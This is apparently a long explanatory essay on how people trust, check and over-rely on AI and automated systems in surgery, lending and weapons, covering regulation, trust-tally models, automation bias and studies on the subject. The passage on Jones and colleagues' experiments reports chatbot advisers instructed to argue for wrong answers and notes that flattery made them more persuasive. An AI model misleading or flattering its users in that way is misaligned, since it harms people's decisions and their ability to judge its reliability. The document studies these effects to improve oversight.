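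The FDA's checks are also poorly suited to systems that change. epocrates' *AI surgical robots are coming, but regulation isn't ready* (2026), a summary of the article by Granados and colleagues, notes that regulators authorise a device as it is at approval, while some AI systems keep learning afterwards. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes in advance, but this helps only with changes the manufacturer foresaw.

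The FDA has also lost some of the people who did this work. One unit had about 40 AI scientists, who tried to "break" the AI models in medical devices and checked whether they got worse over time. About 15 of those scientists left in early 2025, some through layoffs, people inside the agency told Reuters. The health department says the FDA still applies the same rigorous standards.

**Banks.** US bank supervisors ask for something closer to a measured record. From 2011, their main guidance was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its own 2011 version the same day in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

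The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes good practice before and after a model goes into use. Banks generally validate a model first. If an urgent need forces them to use it sooner, they should tell the people concerned about its limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Once the model is in use, they compare its outputs with actual results and check whether new products, customers or market conditions have made it less accurate. They also consider whether several models share data or assumptions that could make them fail together. Banks should also validate models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

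The guidance is voluntary. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional credit scores but not generative AI or AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves.

The OCC addressed those in November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The agency now uses that term for AI in general, following a presidential order. Under the framework, controls may tighten as the consequences of failure grow, however simple the technology. For example, the OCC says a basic rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026),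 a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that a bank may reassess each use after a material change and monitor both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. The framework creates no new requirements for banks.

**Weapons.** The main US text is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. This partly addresses the decoy problem, although testers can only try the decoys they think of. If the system changes after its first operational tests, developers must test it again to check that its safety features still work.

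The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts some systems, including human-supervised defences against sudden missile attacks on ships and bases, and allows waivers for urgent military need. It does not specify how many trials are enough.

The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to enable the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limitations and, according to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, to "remain aware" of this tendency. A loan officer can be aware of it and still miss the model's errors, and Article 14 does not require the provider to show that the officer would catch them. Article 15 is more directly useful for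 calibration because it requires the instructions to state how accurate the system is.

Neither article applies yet to credit scoring or medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management, and the rest are still in development.

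The law firm Cooley says that models lawfully on the market by the relevant date need not meet the new rules until their design changes significantly. An older credit model could therefore remain exempt from Article 14 for years. The Act does not cover systems built exclusively for military use.

### Letting a system earn its authority

If regulators won't say how much testing is enough, a hospital, bank or army has to decide for itself. One approach is staged autonomy, in which a system gains more authority as its record grows. At first it might run in the background while people make decisions without seeing its output. Next it gives advice, then acts with a person's approval, and later acts alone within set limits. If it fails or its software changes, it can go back a stage.

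Starting with low stakes lets the system build up a record on real cases while its mistakes do little damage. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent pay suppliers up to $1,000 at a time and checks every payment afterwards. After 300 payments without an error, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. If a failure loses the whole payment, the expected loss is at most about $10 per payment. After 3,000 error-free payments the bound is 0.1%, so the bank could raise the limit to $10,000 without raising the maximum expected loss. The bound is roughly inversely proportional to the number of error-free payments, so the limit can rise in proportion to that number.

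This calculation assumes that $10,000 payments resemble $1,000 ones, which may be false. The larger payments may more often go to new suppliers or foreign accounts, and they are more attractive to fraudsters. If 2% of the small payments were difficult in these ways, the 3,000 clean payments included only about 60 difficult ones, so the failure rate on difficult payments could still be 5%. If half of the larger payments are difficult, their overall failure rate could be about 2.5%, and the expected loss $250 per payment instead of $10.

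A careful hospital starts a new robot on straightforward patients and leaves the complicated ones to surgeons, so the robot may finish thousands of operations with no record on complicated patients. Supervision can hide failures. If a surgeon stops the robot just before it cuts an artery, the operation would count as a success in a record of patient outcomes. Counting every intervention as a failure would be safer, but it would overcount failures because surgeons will sometimes stop a robot that was about to do the right thing.

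The obvious remedy is to keep a separate record for each kind of case and widen the system's authority only for the kinds it has handled well. This is slow for rare cases. If 2% of payments are difficult, the bank needs about 150,000 payments to collect 3,000 difficult ones. It can test the agent sooner on invented difficult payments, but these may not match real ones well. The bank also has to recognise difficult payments when they arrive, and the most dangerous ones may look routine.

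Until a system's record is long enough, people have to handle the difficult cases. This may be the best available arrangement, but it leaves them with whatever the machine cannot do, which is part of what Parasuraman and Riley meant by the abuse of automation. A surgeon, for example, would operate only on the hardest patients and no longer have the routine operations she used to practise on.

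## How trust changes after a system errs

A user's trust in a system can change much faster than the record a hospital or bank keeps on it, which changes one case at a time. A surgeon who has followed an overlay through dozens of operations may stop looking at it after it draws one line in the wrong place. Whether she is overreacting depends on what the error revealed about the system.

### Trust as a running tally

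Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat a person's trust as a tally of good and bad experiences:

trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount, usually a larger one, to b. The starting values of a and b represent what the person believed before using the system. Together, a and b define a beta distribution, which describes beliefs about an unknown proportion, and the fraction is its average.

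Suppose the surgeon starts with a = 8 and b = 2, so her trust is 0.80. Each correct line adds 1 to a. The overlay then suggests a bad line.

| | Failure adds 1 to b | Failure adds 3 to b |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before the failure | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Trust after the failure | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Successes needed to return to 0.80 | 4 | 12 |

These weights are illustrative, but they show why trust can be slow to recover. If she uses the overlay twice a week and weights failures at 3, she needs six weeks of correct lines to return to her earlier level of trust.

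Some of the fall is reasonable. Even with equal weights, a success at this point raises her trust by only 0.02 while a failure lowers it by 0.07, because a failure is more surprising from a system that usually works. Any overreaction comes from the extra weight. After many cases, trust in the model settles at

r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the system's reliability, s is the weight of a success and f is the weight of a failure. With equal weights, trust in a system that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.90. If failures count three times as much, it settles at 0.75, and more experience won't raise it. The surgeon would then under-trust the system permanently, at least if her trust is meant as an estimate of its reliability, which a rating on a slider may not be.

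Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats. An automatic detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable helped them, and they reported their trust in it after each of 100 trials. The model used each person's first ten reports and every tenth one after that. Its predictions were typically off by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models. For most people, the model fit best when it gave the detector's failures more weight than its successes.

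The model did not fit everyone. Some people, whom Guo and Yang call oscillators, had trust that swung up and down in ways the detector's performance didn't explain. Four others, whom they call disbelievers, reported almost no trust throughout. The model also assumes that people learn immediately whether the system succeeded, which they do in a drone simulator but rarely do with loan decisions.

### What people did after seeing errors

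The idea that failures weigh more than successes came from earlier experiments. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003), university students looked at slides of terrain and said whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer. Across three studies, the students at first assumed the aid was trustworthy and reliable. After seeing an aid make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable ones. Students who learned why the aid might err trusted it and relied on it more, even when this wasn't warranted.

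In the first of five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted the class percentile that real business students had achieved. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Before a paid round of forecasts, some people saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus.

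The model forecast more accurately than the participants, missing by 23 percentile points on average in the practice round while they missed by 27. In a second task, ranking US states by airline passengers, it missed by about 4 ranks and they missed by about 8. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts, and 83% of them saw the model do better, but the 741 as a group were still among the least likely to bet on it. When the researchers counted only people who had seen the model do better, the effect remained in three of the four studies, and in the other it could have been due to chance.

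In the first study, people who had not seen the model perform rated their confidence in it at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.49 for those who had. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 without practice and 2.47 after it, a difference that could have been due to chance.

People who had expected more accurate forecasts were right to lose some confidence in the model, because a miss of 23 percentile points is large. But they misjudged how the model compared with the human. People who had seen both sets of forecasts were about equally confident in each, and most still chose the human.

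That choice also depended on how good people thought their own estimates were. Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants for estimates within 5 points of the truth and others for estimates within 20. The easier target hardly changed confidence in the model, but it raised people's confidence in themselves from about 2.7 to 3.2 and made them less likely to choose the model. If a bank's loan officers abandon a model, the cause may therefore be increased self-confidence rather than a loss of trust in the model.

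All of these participants were students or people recruited online. Researchers have since looked for the same reaction in investors and in officers who receive targeting advice.

### What makes the fall larger or smaller

**Early errors.** In the tally model, a failure lowers trust less as experience builds up. If the surgeon had ten times as much experience (a = 80, b = 20), a failure of weight 3 would lower her trust from 0.80 to 0.78 instead of 0.62. She would still need 12 successes to recover fully. The order of successes and failures doesn't affect her final level of trust, as long as she keeps watching.

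She may switch the overlay off after an early error and never see the correct lines that would have restored her trust. This is a stronger reason to worry about early errors than the size of the drop in trust, and it applies especially to autonomous systems, which people can observe only by using them. Most of Guo and Yang's participants showed large swings in trust at the start and steadier trust later, but the broader evidence on timing is limited. Sanchez, in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, a dissertation that used a simulated farm vehicle, noted that earlier research had looked mainly at how often automation errs and had almost ignored how its errors are spread over time.

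People lose more trust when a system fails at something they find easy. In two target-detection experiments, some people worked with an aid that made mistakes on easy images, and others with an aid that made mistakes only on hard ones. The first group trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more on the hard images, where they most needed help.

When a human colleague gets an easy case wrong, it makes sense to expect errors on harder ones, since a radiologist who misses an obvious fracture will probably miss subtle ones too. Software, however, can fail at easy tasks and still do well at hard ones. A credit model might misread a salary typed in the wrong format, a mistake any clerk would catch, and still predict defaults better than the clerk does. Users can also spot easy errors without being told, so a system that makes only subtle mistakes can keep their trust while making more mistakes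 overall.

**Severe errors.** Guo and Yang list the magnitude of an error among the influences on trust, but their model leaves it out. Every failure adds the same amount to b, whether the overlay's line was a millimetre off in fatty tissue or beside an artery.

Both lines are evidence of the same inaccuracy, so they should lower trust in the overlay's accuracy equally. They differ in how much harm the next error could do, and so in how sure a surgeon should be before cutting. After a bad scare, a surgeon may be right to ignore the overlay near arteries even if she thinks it is as accurate as before. Her reliance has fallen while her trust is unchanged, but a log of her overrides would look like algorithm aversion. It is also a mistake to dismiss a large error because nobody got hurt. A line drawn five centimetres from the tumour, where nobody would cut, may reveal a worse fault than the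 one that grazed an artery.

**Control over the output.** In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. They asked 288 people to forecast high-school students' percentiles on a maths test and told them that the model was off by 17.5 points on average. When people couldn't change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points.

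How much people could adjust the model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose to use it. In another experiment, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 points, 71% by up to 5, and 68% by up to 2. People allowed 2 points adjusted the forecasts by only 1.3 on average. In a final experiment, people who had been able to adjust the forecasts did not lose confidence in the model after it erred, and they were more willing to keep using it. Over the longer run, people limited to small adjustments also made better forecasts than people who could change them freely.

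This worked out well because the model was better than the people. A two-point adjustment can do almost nothing to fix a forecast that misses by 17.5 points, so people's greater willingness to use the model did not come from correcting its errors. The same slight control would presumably make them just as comfortable with a bad model.

### Preferring the algorithm

By contrast, six experiments in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people followed advice on numerical estimates and forecasts more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference was weaker when the alternative was their own judgment. It was also weaker among professional forecasters, who discounted the algorithm's advice and made less accurate forecasts as a result.

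The two sets of findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues mostly tested people who had no record of the algorithm's mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also favoured the model before they had seen it perform. In the airline task, for instance, those who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.75 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.92. Dzindolet's students also started out trusting their aid. So people often begin with more confidence in a machine than in themselves or other people, and lose that confidence when they see it make errors.

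The combination predicts that people who never learn of a system's errors will keep trusting it, however bad it is. In 2026, psychologists tested this with AI advisers that were always wrong.

### Advisers that were never right

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on reasoning questions with two possible answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One question was whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth the same size would be smoother. The questions were hard enough that people working alone got about half right.

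Each person answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser was usually a chatbot running one of OpenAI's language models, which the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the person, and the researchers recorded whether the person switched to its answer. Only some people learned the correct answer after each conversation.

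| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, person unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI, person unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI, person sure and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI, person sure and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

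The percentages are the shares of people who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. In the first two experiments, of 123 and 128 students, that conversation was about the question the student had been least sure about. The adviser's record made a large difference when people got feedback, but without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times.

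The first two experiments took place at different times, so the third randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also made persuasion harder by having the adviser argue for the wrong answer on the last question, which was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. With feedback, 67% of students followed the adviser that had been helpful and 21% followed the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily have been chance.

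The 67% figure shows how much people learned from feedback, but it is not a success, because all of those people gave up a right answer. They had learned that the adviser was usually right but not how to spot the time it was wrong. The adviser's record was also only four successes long. By the formula for clean runs, that puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at 53%, so a system that is wrong half the time could produce the same record. People who had been 95% sure of their answer had good reason to keep it.

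Feedback did not fully protect people from a bad adviser either. In the first experiment, students who had just learned that the adviser had been wrong four times in a row still switched to its answer 61% of the time. Some of this switching was guesswork, since the researchers estimated that people this unsure would switch about 40% of the time by chance. But the same students rated the adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, so they often followed an adviser they distrusted.

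Something similar happened in the second experiment, where the students received no feedback. In the first four conversations, which were about answers the students felt confident in, the adviser that was always wrong won 53% of its disagreements and the one that was always right won 83%. The students resisted many of the false arguments but did not conclude that the adviser making them was unreliable, and by the fifth conversation it was as persuasive as the one that was always right.

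In the tally, a failure the user doesn't recognise adds nothing to b and may even add to a. Suppose the loan officer weights failures at 3 and his model is right 85% of the time. If he learned of every error, his trust would settle at 0.65. If he noticed only half of them and counted the rest as successes, it would settle at 0.80, much closer to the model's true rate of 0.85. If he noticed none, it would drift towards 1. Someone who overreacts to the errors he sees can therefore look well calibrated because he misses so many others, and showing him more of them could push his trust too low.

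For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited US adults online and gave some of them another participant as the adviser. Across all conversations, including those in which the adviser supported the person's first answer, people ended up giving the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. A perfect record helped the AI a great deal but hardly helped the human advisers. This may be because the humans often didn't understand the answers they had to defend; one supported a correct answer by claiming that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity".

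The experiment also tested whether trust grows with good experience. In its first conversation, before it had any record, the AI won 83% of disagreements. After four correct answers it won 90%, a rise that was not statistically significant. A fairer comparison, which matched how often the AI was arguing for the correct answer, showed a rise from 74% to 90%, which was barely significant. Trust in the AI began high, rose slightly if at all with success, and fell with evidence of error.

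The first three experiments used undergraduates at one American university who weren't paid for correct answers. The advisers had also been told to mislead them, whereas a medical or credit system usually errs by accident. A surgeon questioning an overlay has more knowledge and more to lose than a student discussing billiard balls. But unlike the students who received feedback, she isn't told the right answer a minute later.

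### Repairing trust

After an error, the hospital needs to know how often the overlay is right before it tries to restore the surgeon's trust. Suppose her trust has just fallen from 0.80 to 0.62. If the overlay is right 92% of the time, she now underestimates it even more than before, and the hospital has a reason to rebuild her trust. If it is right only 60% of the time, her trust is now nearly accurate, and raising it back to 0.80 will do harm.

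**Visible correction.** People may forgive an error if they see somebody catch it. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, but with an AI correcting a human rather than the reverse. They had 157 people plan a term's courses with a simulated human adviser. In some groups, the adviser missed that one of the chosen courses was invalid. Depending on the group, the adviser fixed the mistake alone, asked an AI to check the plan, or worked with an AI that monitored the conversation and flagged the problem unprompted. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

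People who had seen a mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use that adviser again, even though the mistake had cost them nothing. The AI that caught the mistake gained no trust. Trust in the adviser fell least when the AI monitored automatically and most when there was no AI, but these differences could have been due to chance. Kim and colleagues also cite Han and Ko (2025), who found that later corrections partly repaired the sharp loss of trust after a conspicuous error.

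Course planning is a low-stakes task, and each person had only one session. If the pattern holds elsewhere, though, it gives professionals a reason to hide or skip software checks of their work. A financial adviser whose software catches his mistake in front of a client loses standing. If he runs the check in private or not at all, the client will trust him more but know less about him.

The students in Dzindolet's study trusted the aid more once they knew why it might err, whether or not it deserved their trust. Such explanations lead users to excuse errors. To improve calibration, an explanation has to help them identify the cases where the aid is likely to be wrong.

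Suppose a surgical overlay has drawn 100 lines and 10 were wrong. The surgeon knows only that it is right 90% of the time. The manufacturer then explains that blood on the lens confuses the software, so she reviews the lines and finds that 9 of the 20 drawn with blood on the lens were wrong, compared with 1 of the 80 drawn with a clear view. She can now expect the overlay to be right about 99% of the time when the view is clear and 55% of the time when it isn't. Her trust has gone up for most cases and down sharply for the rest, which is better than restoring it to 90% for all of them. Displaying the system's confidence in each case is meant to achieve the same result.

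The explanation also has to be true, and it has to describe cases the surgeon can recognise during an operation. "The model had incomplete data" doesn't meet the second requirement, because it could explain any error after the fact and gives her no way to predict the next one.

Apologies and promises are not evidence about accuracy. A manufacturer's apology can be evidence about what Lee and See call purpose, for example by showing that the company accepts responsibility for the fault. An apology displayed by the software is weaker evidence, because a developer can add it without changing anything else. A promise that the fault won't recur is only as credible as the repair behind it. If the company has changed the software, the surgeon should start a new tally, with small values of a and b, rather than return to her old level of trust.

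A system that can talk may persuade people when it shouldn't, and can keep its users for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In Jones and colleagues' conversations, the odds that the AI would win a disagreement were about two and a half times as high when its first message flattered the person. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign flattery at random. They did randomly assign whether people had a conversation, and in the third experiment conversation persuaded 42% of people, compared with 17% for a bare statement of the adviser's answer.

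Restoring trust in a system is most harmful when its errors were not accidents. In the first experiment, participants whose adviser was always wrong could tell that it was unreliable, but they rated honest mistakes and deliberate misdirection as almost equally likely explanations. An investor whose automated adviser keeps recommending expensive funds is in a similar position. If the provider earns more from those funds, an apology for a "data issue" could restore the investor's trust while the cause of the bad advice remains.

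## Why users miss a system's errors

An error lowers trust only if people notice it. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, students who got no feedback followed an adviser that had always been wrong as readily as one that had always been right. Professionals can often check a system against other evidence. A surgeon can look at the tissue beneath the overlay, and a loan officer can open the payslips in the file. They still miss errors, sometimes because they don't check this evidence and sometimes because they follow the system despite it.

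### Missing alerts, wrong alerts and contrary evidence

Users make an omission error when they fail to act because the system gave no alert, and a commission error when they act on a wrong alert or recommendation. Participants in the study *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* made both, overlooking prescribing errors that the software hadn't flagged and acting on alerts that were clinically wrong. But they made far fewer mistakes when the software correctly flagged a prescribing error, so a hospital that switched off the alerts to prevent over-reliance could end up with more bad prescriptions.

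The philosophical paper *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system without consulting readily available contrary evidence. In the strong form, the person knows about the evidence and follows the system anyway.

| | Doesn't look at the evidence | Sees it and follows the system |
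|---|---|---|
| No alert | The overlay marks no blood vessel, and the surgeon cuts without checking | She sees what looks like a vessel but cuts because the overlay hasn't marked it |
| Wrong advice | The loan officer approves without opening the payslips | He reads payslips showing that the income is too low, and approves |

Jovchevski and colleagues compare the weak form to negligence. They object more to the strong form, because the operator defers to the machine on a decision that calls for human judgment. But deferring can be the right choice. The loan officer's model is more accurate than he is, so he would usually do well to follow it over a hunch, but not over a payslip proving that someone typed in the wrong salary.

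### The cost of checking

Checking takes time, which may be better spent elsewhere. Let e be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss that catching it would prevent, and k the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

e × d × L > k

Suppose a call to an applicant's employer costs the bank $30 of the loan officer's time and reveals half of the model's errors. As before, a default costs $9,000 and a lost customer $1,000. The call is worth making before an approval if more than 0.7% of the model's approvals are wrong, and before a rejection if more than 6% of its rejections are. If the model is wrong 15% of the time on both, the loan officer should check both. If it is wrong 3% of the time, he should check only approvals and accept that some errors will get through.

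A loan officer may stop checking the system's decisions sooner than the bank would like. He bears much of the burden of checking, because it lengthens his queue, but most of the loss from an error falls on the bank or the applicant.

People also have less reason to check a system when checks rarely reveal anything. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies of people working with automation. Most researchers had believed that automation bias arose only when people were doing several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera also found it in people doing a single task, usually a diagnosis in which the automation's output was hard to verify. The evidence on workload is mixed, however, since neither harder tasks nor interruptions affected automation bias in the prescribing experiment.

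Researchers disagree about whether people skip checks to save effort or because they trust the system too much. Jovchevski and colleagues describe experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues that suggest each explanation holds in different conditions. When all the relevant information was easy to see, people who believed computers made better decisions were much more likely to follow wrong advice. When the information took more work to find, that belief mattered less, and attention and effort mattered more.

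*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when reporting an error takes extra work. The researchers showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse-gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. They had prepared the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models make. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

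People who had to type corrections flagged fewer figures, so they missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer of its correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the researchers found no difference in accuracy after adjusting for participants' characteristics. Having to type corrections seems to have made people readier to accept the AI's figures without making them worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones. That would still do harm wherever a missed error is much worse than a false alarm.

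A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no difference. It also didn't matter whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong, but people who didn't notice the early errors had no reason to lower their trust.

Some participants had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. The more sceptical among them caught more errors and were more accurate overall. But four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, and scepticism helps when errors are that common. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the same scepticism might lower accuracy.

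### The reliability paradox

People tend to check a system less when it is usually right. As a result, they miss a larger share of errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, a paradox described in Lyell and Coiera's review. Users have more reason to keep checking a system whose accuracy varies. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, explain that higher accuracy strengthens trust, and that users who see a system as highly reliable often stop examining its output critically.

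A more accurate system also makes fewer errors for users to miss. The rate of uncaught errors is the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that users miss. The invented figures below show how an increase in that share can counteract a lower error rate.

| Model | Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Share the user misses | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 40% | 40 |
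| Small improvement | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| Large improvement | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |

The small improvement halves the model's errors but makes the final decisions slightly worse, because the user has almost stopped checking. This effect is limited because the user can't miss more errors than the model makes. With the original model, 40 errors in 1,000 got through, so any model that makes fewer than 40 is safer, even if the user accepts everything it recommends.

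Rare errors are hard to catch even for a user who stays alert. Suppose a loan officer becomes suspicious of 80% of the model's wrong recommendations and 10% of its right ones. If the model is wrong on 150 files in 1,000, he is suspicious of 205 files and right about 120 of them (59%). If it is wrong on only 10 in 1,000, he is suspicious of 107 files and right about 8 of them (7%). He is equally good at spotting errors in both cases, but in the second, following up a suspicion nearly always wastes his time. He may learn to ignore his doubts, much as operators learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false.

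As AI systems become more accurate, fewer errors should eventually get through, but the person checking will contribute less to that result. A hospital that measured what share of an old system's errors its surgeons caught can't assume they will catch the same share with a better one. In the table, a user who still caught 60% of the most accurate model's errors would let through 4 in 1,000 instead of 9.5. The remaining errors may also be harder to see if developers fix the obvious ones first. If the hospital gives the better system riskier work because a surgeon is watching, each missed error could do more damage.

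### The pull of a suggestion

People who see a recommendation before forming their own view tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. They may then look mainly for evidence that supports the recommendation.

In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists were much less accurate when they were given a wrong suggestion. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the images looked. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and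 20%.

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The drop in accuracy can't be attributed to anchoring alone, since a radiologist might change a correct first impression out of respect for the AI. The drop is also the difference in accuracy between cases with right and wrong suggestions, so it includes both the loss of good advice and the harm from bad advice.

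An AI's suggestion can also affect how people judge later cases. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 members of the public to diagnose invented patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The researchers had trained one AI on equal numbers of each disease and another mostly on dengue cases, so the second suggested dengue too often. Participants worked through 60 patients with each AI and gave a diagnosis before and after seeing its advice. The researchers chose the cases so that each AI was right half the time.

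| | AI trained on a balanced mix | AI trained mostly on dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice adopted after a wrong first answer | 55% | 12% |
| Wrong advice resisted after a right first answer | 58% | 75% |

People mostly relied too little on the skewed AI. They rejected more of its errors, but also nearly all of its useful corrections. Some of this was reasonable, because the researchers had told them that dengue was very rare in Europe, and an adviser that kept diagnosing it would have seemed faulty.

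Yet the skewed AI still influenced them. As they worked through its cases, they increasingly chose dengue in their first answers, which they gave before seeing any advice on that patient. With the balanced AI, they chose it less often over time. People can apparently reject a system's individual recommendations and still absorb its picture of which diseases are common. The sample was small, and the researchers decided to analyze changes over time only after registering their study plan, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, a doctor who has used the system for a while won't give a fully independent opinion, even when asked before seeing the AI's advice.

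The skewed AI might also have passed a careless test. It was 95% accurate on its dengue-heavy training data but only 73% on a balanced set of patients.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Users could learn about errors they missed if they found out how each case turned out, but in lending they mostly find out about one kind of error. Suppose a model recommends 100 approvals and 100 rejections, and the loan officer follows them all. Ten of the approved borrowers default, and 40 of the rejected applicants would have repaid. The officer eventually learns about the ten defaults but never about the 40 mistaken rejections. The model looks to him 90% accurate on approvals and perfect on rejections, though it is right on only 60% of the latter. If he decides to be more careful, he will probably check more approvals, where the model is already more accurate.

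Users learn less about a system's errors when outcomes arrive late. A borrower may default two years after the officer approved the loan, when the bank has already replaced the model. A surgeon may learn from a scan months later that she left some of a tumour behind, but be unable to tell whether the line the system drew on her screen caused the error.

### Blame and defaults

A user can also notice an error and not correct it. A system's recommendation becomes the default, and a person who departs from it and is wrong may be in more trouble than one who made the same mistake by following it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this situation mathematically.

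In a lending version of their model, the bank loses C = $1,000 when it rejects a good customer and D = $9,000 when a borrower defaults. By the earlier threshold formula, it should approve whenever the chance of default is no more than C / (C + D), or 10%. Now suppose the algorithm recommends rejection. If the officer approves the loan anyway and the borrower defaults, he suffers an extra personal penalty B, such as an audit or a reprimand. He will approve only when the chance of default is no more than

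C / (C + D + B)

If a loan officer dreads being reprimanded for a default as much as a $10,000 loss, the highest chance of default he will accept falls to 5%. If he puts an applicant's chance of default at 7% after considering the algorithm's recommendation, the bank's expected cost is $630 if he approves the loan and $930 if he rejects it, so the bank would want him to approve. But the possible reprimand raises his own expected cost of approving to $1,330, so he rejects the loan.

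The officer in this example has estimated the risk correctly and trusts the algorithm as much as he should. Teaching him about automation bias wouldn't change his decision, but a different policy on overrides might. The penalty also gives him less reason to check, because he wouldn't act on the evidence he found.

McLaughlin and Spiess also allow for a penalty for choosing the safe option when the recommendation is to take the risk. In lending, that penalty is probably small, because wrongful rejections are rarely discovered. Blame would then mainly make loan officers more likely to follow recommendations to reject.

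The same threat of blame could make doctors order tests they think unnecessary, or judges jail defendants they would otherwise release. McLaughlin and Spiess show that an algorithm can sometimes improve decisions by giving no recommendation when it is unsure. This withholds some information, but people can then use their own judgment without being blamed for going against a recommendation. How much difference it would make depends on how heavily people weigh that blame, which a bank would have to find out from its own staff.

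### Loss of skill

Checking an AI's work takes much of the skill needed to do the work unaided, and people who rely on a system get less practice. *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* (Harvey, 2025) reports on a study in a Lancet journal of experienced doctors who used AI to help spot signs of colon cancer. The doctors became worse at finding these signs when the AI was unavailable.

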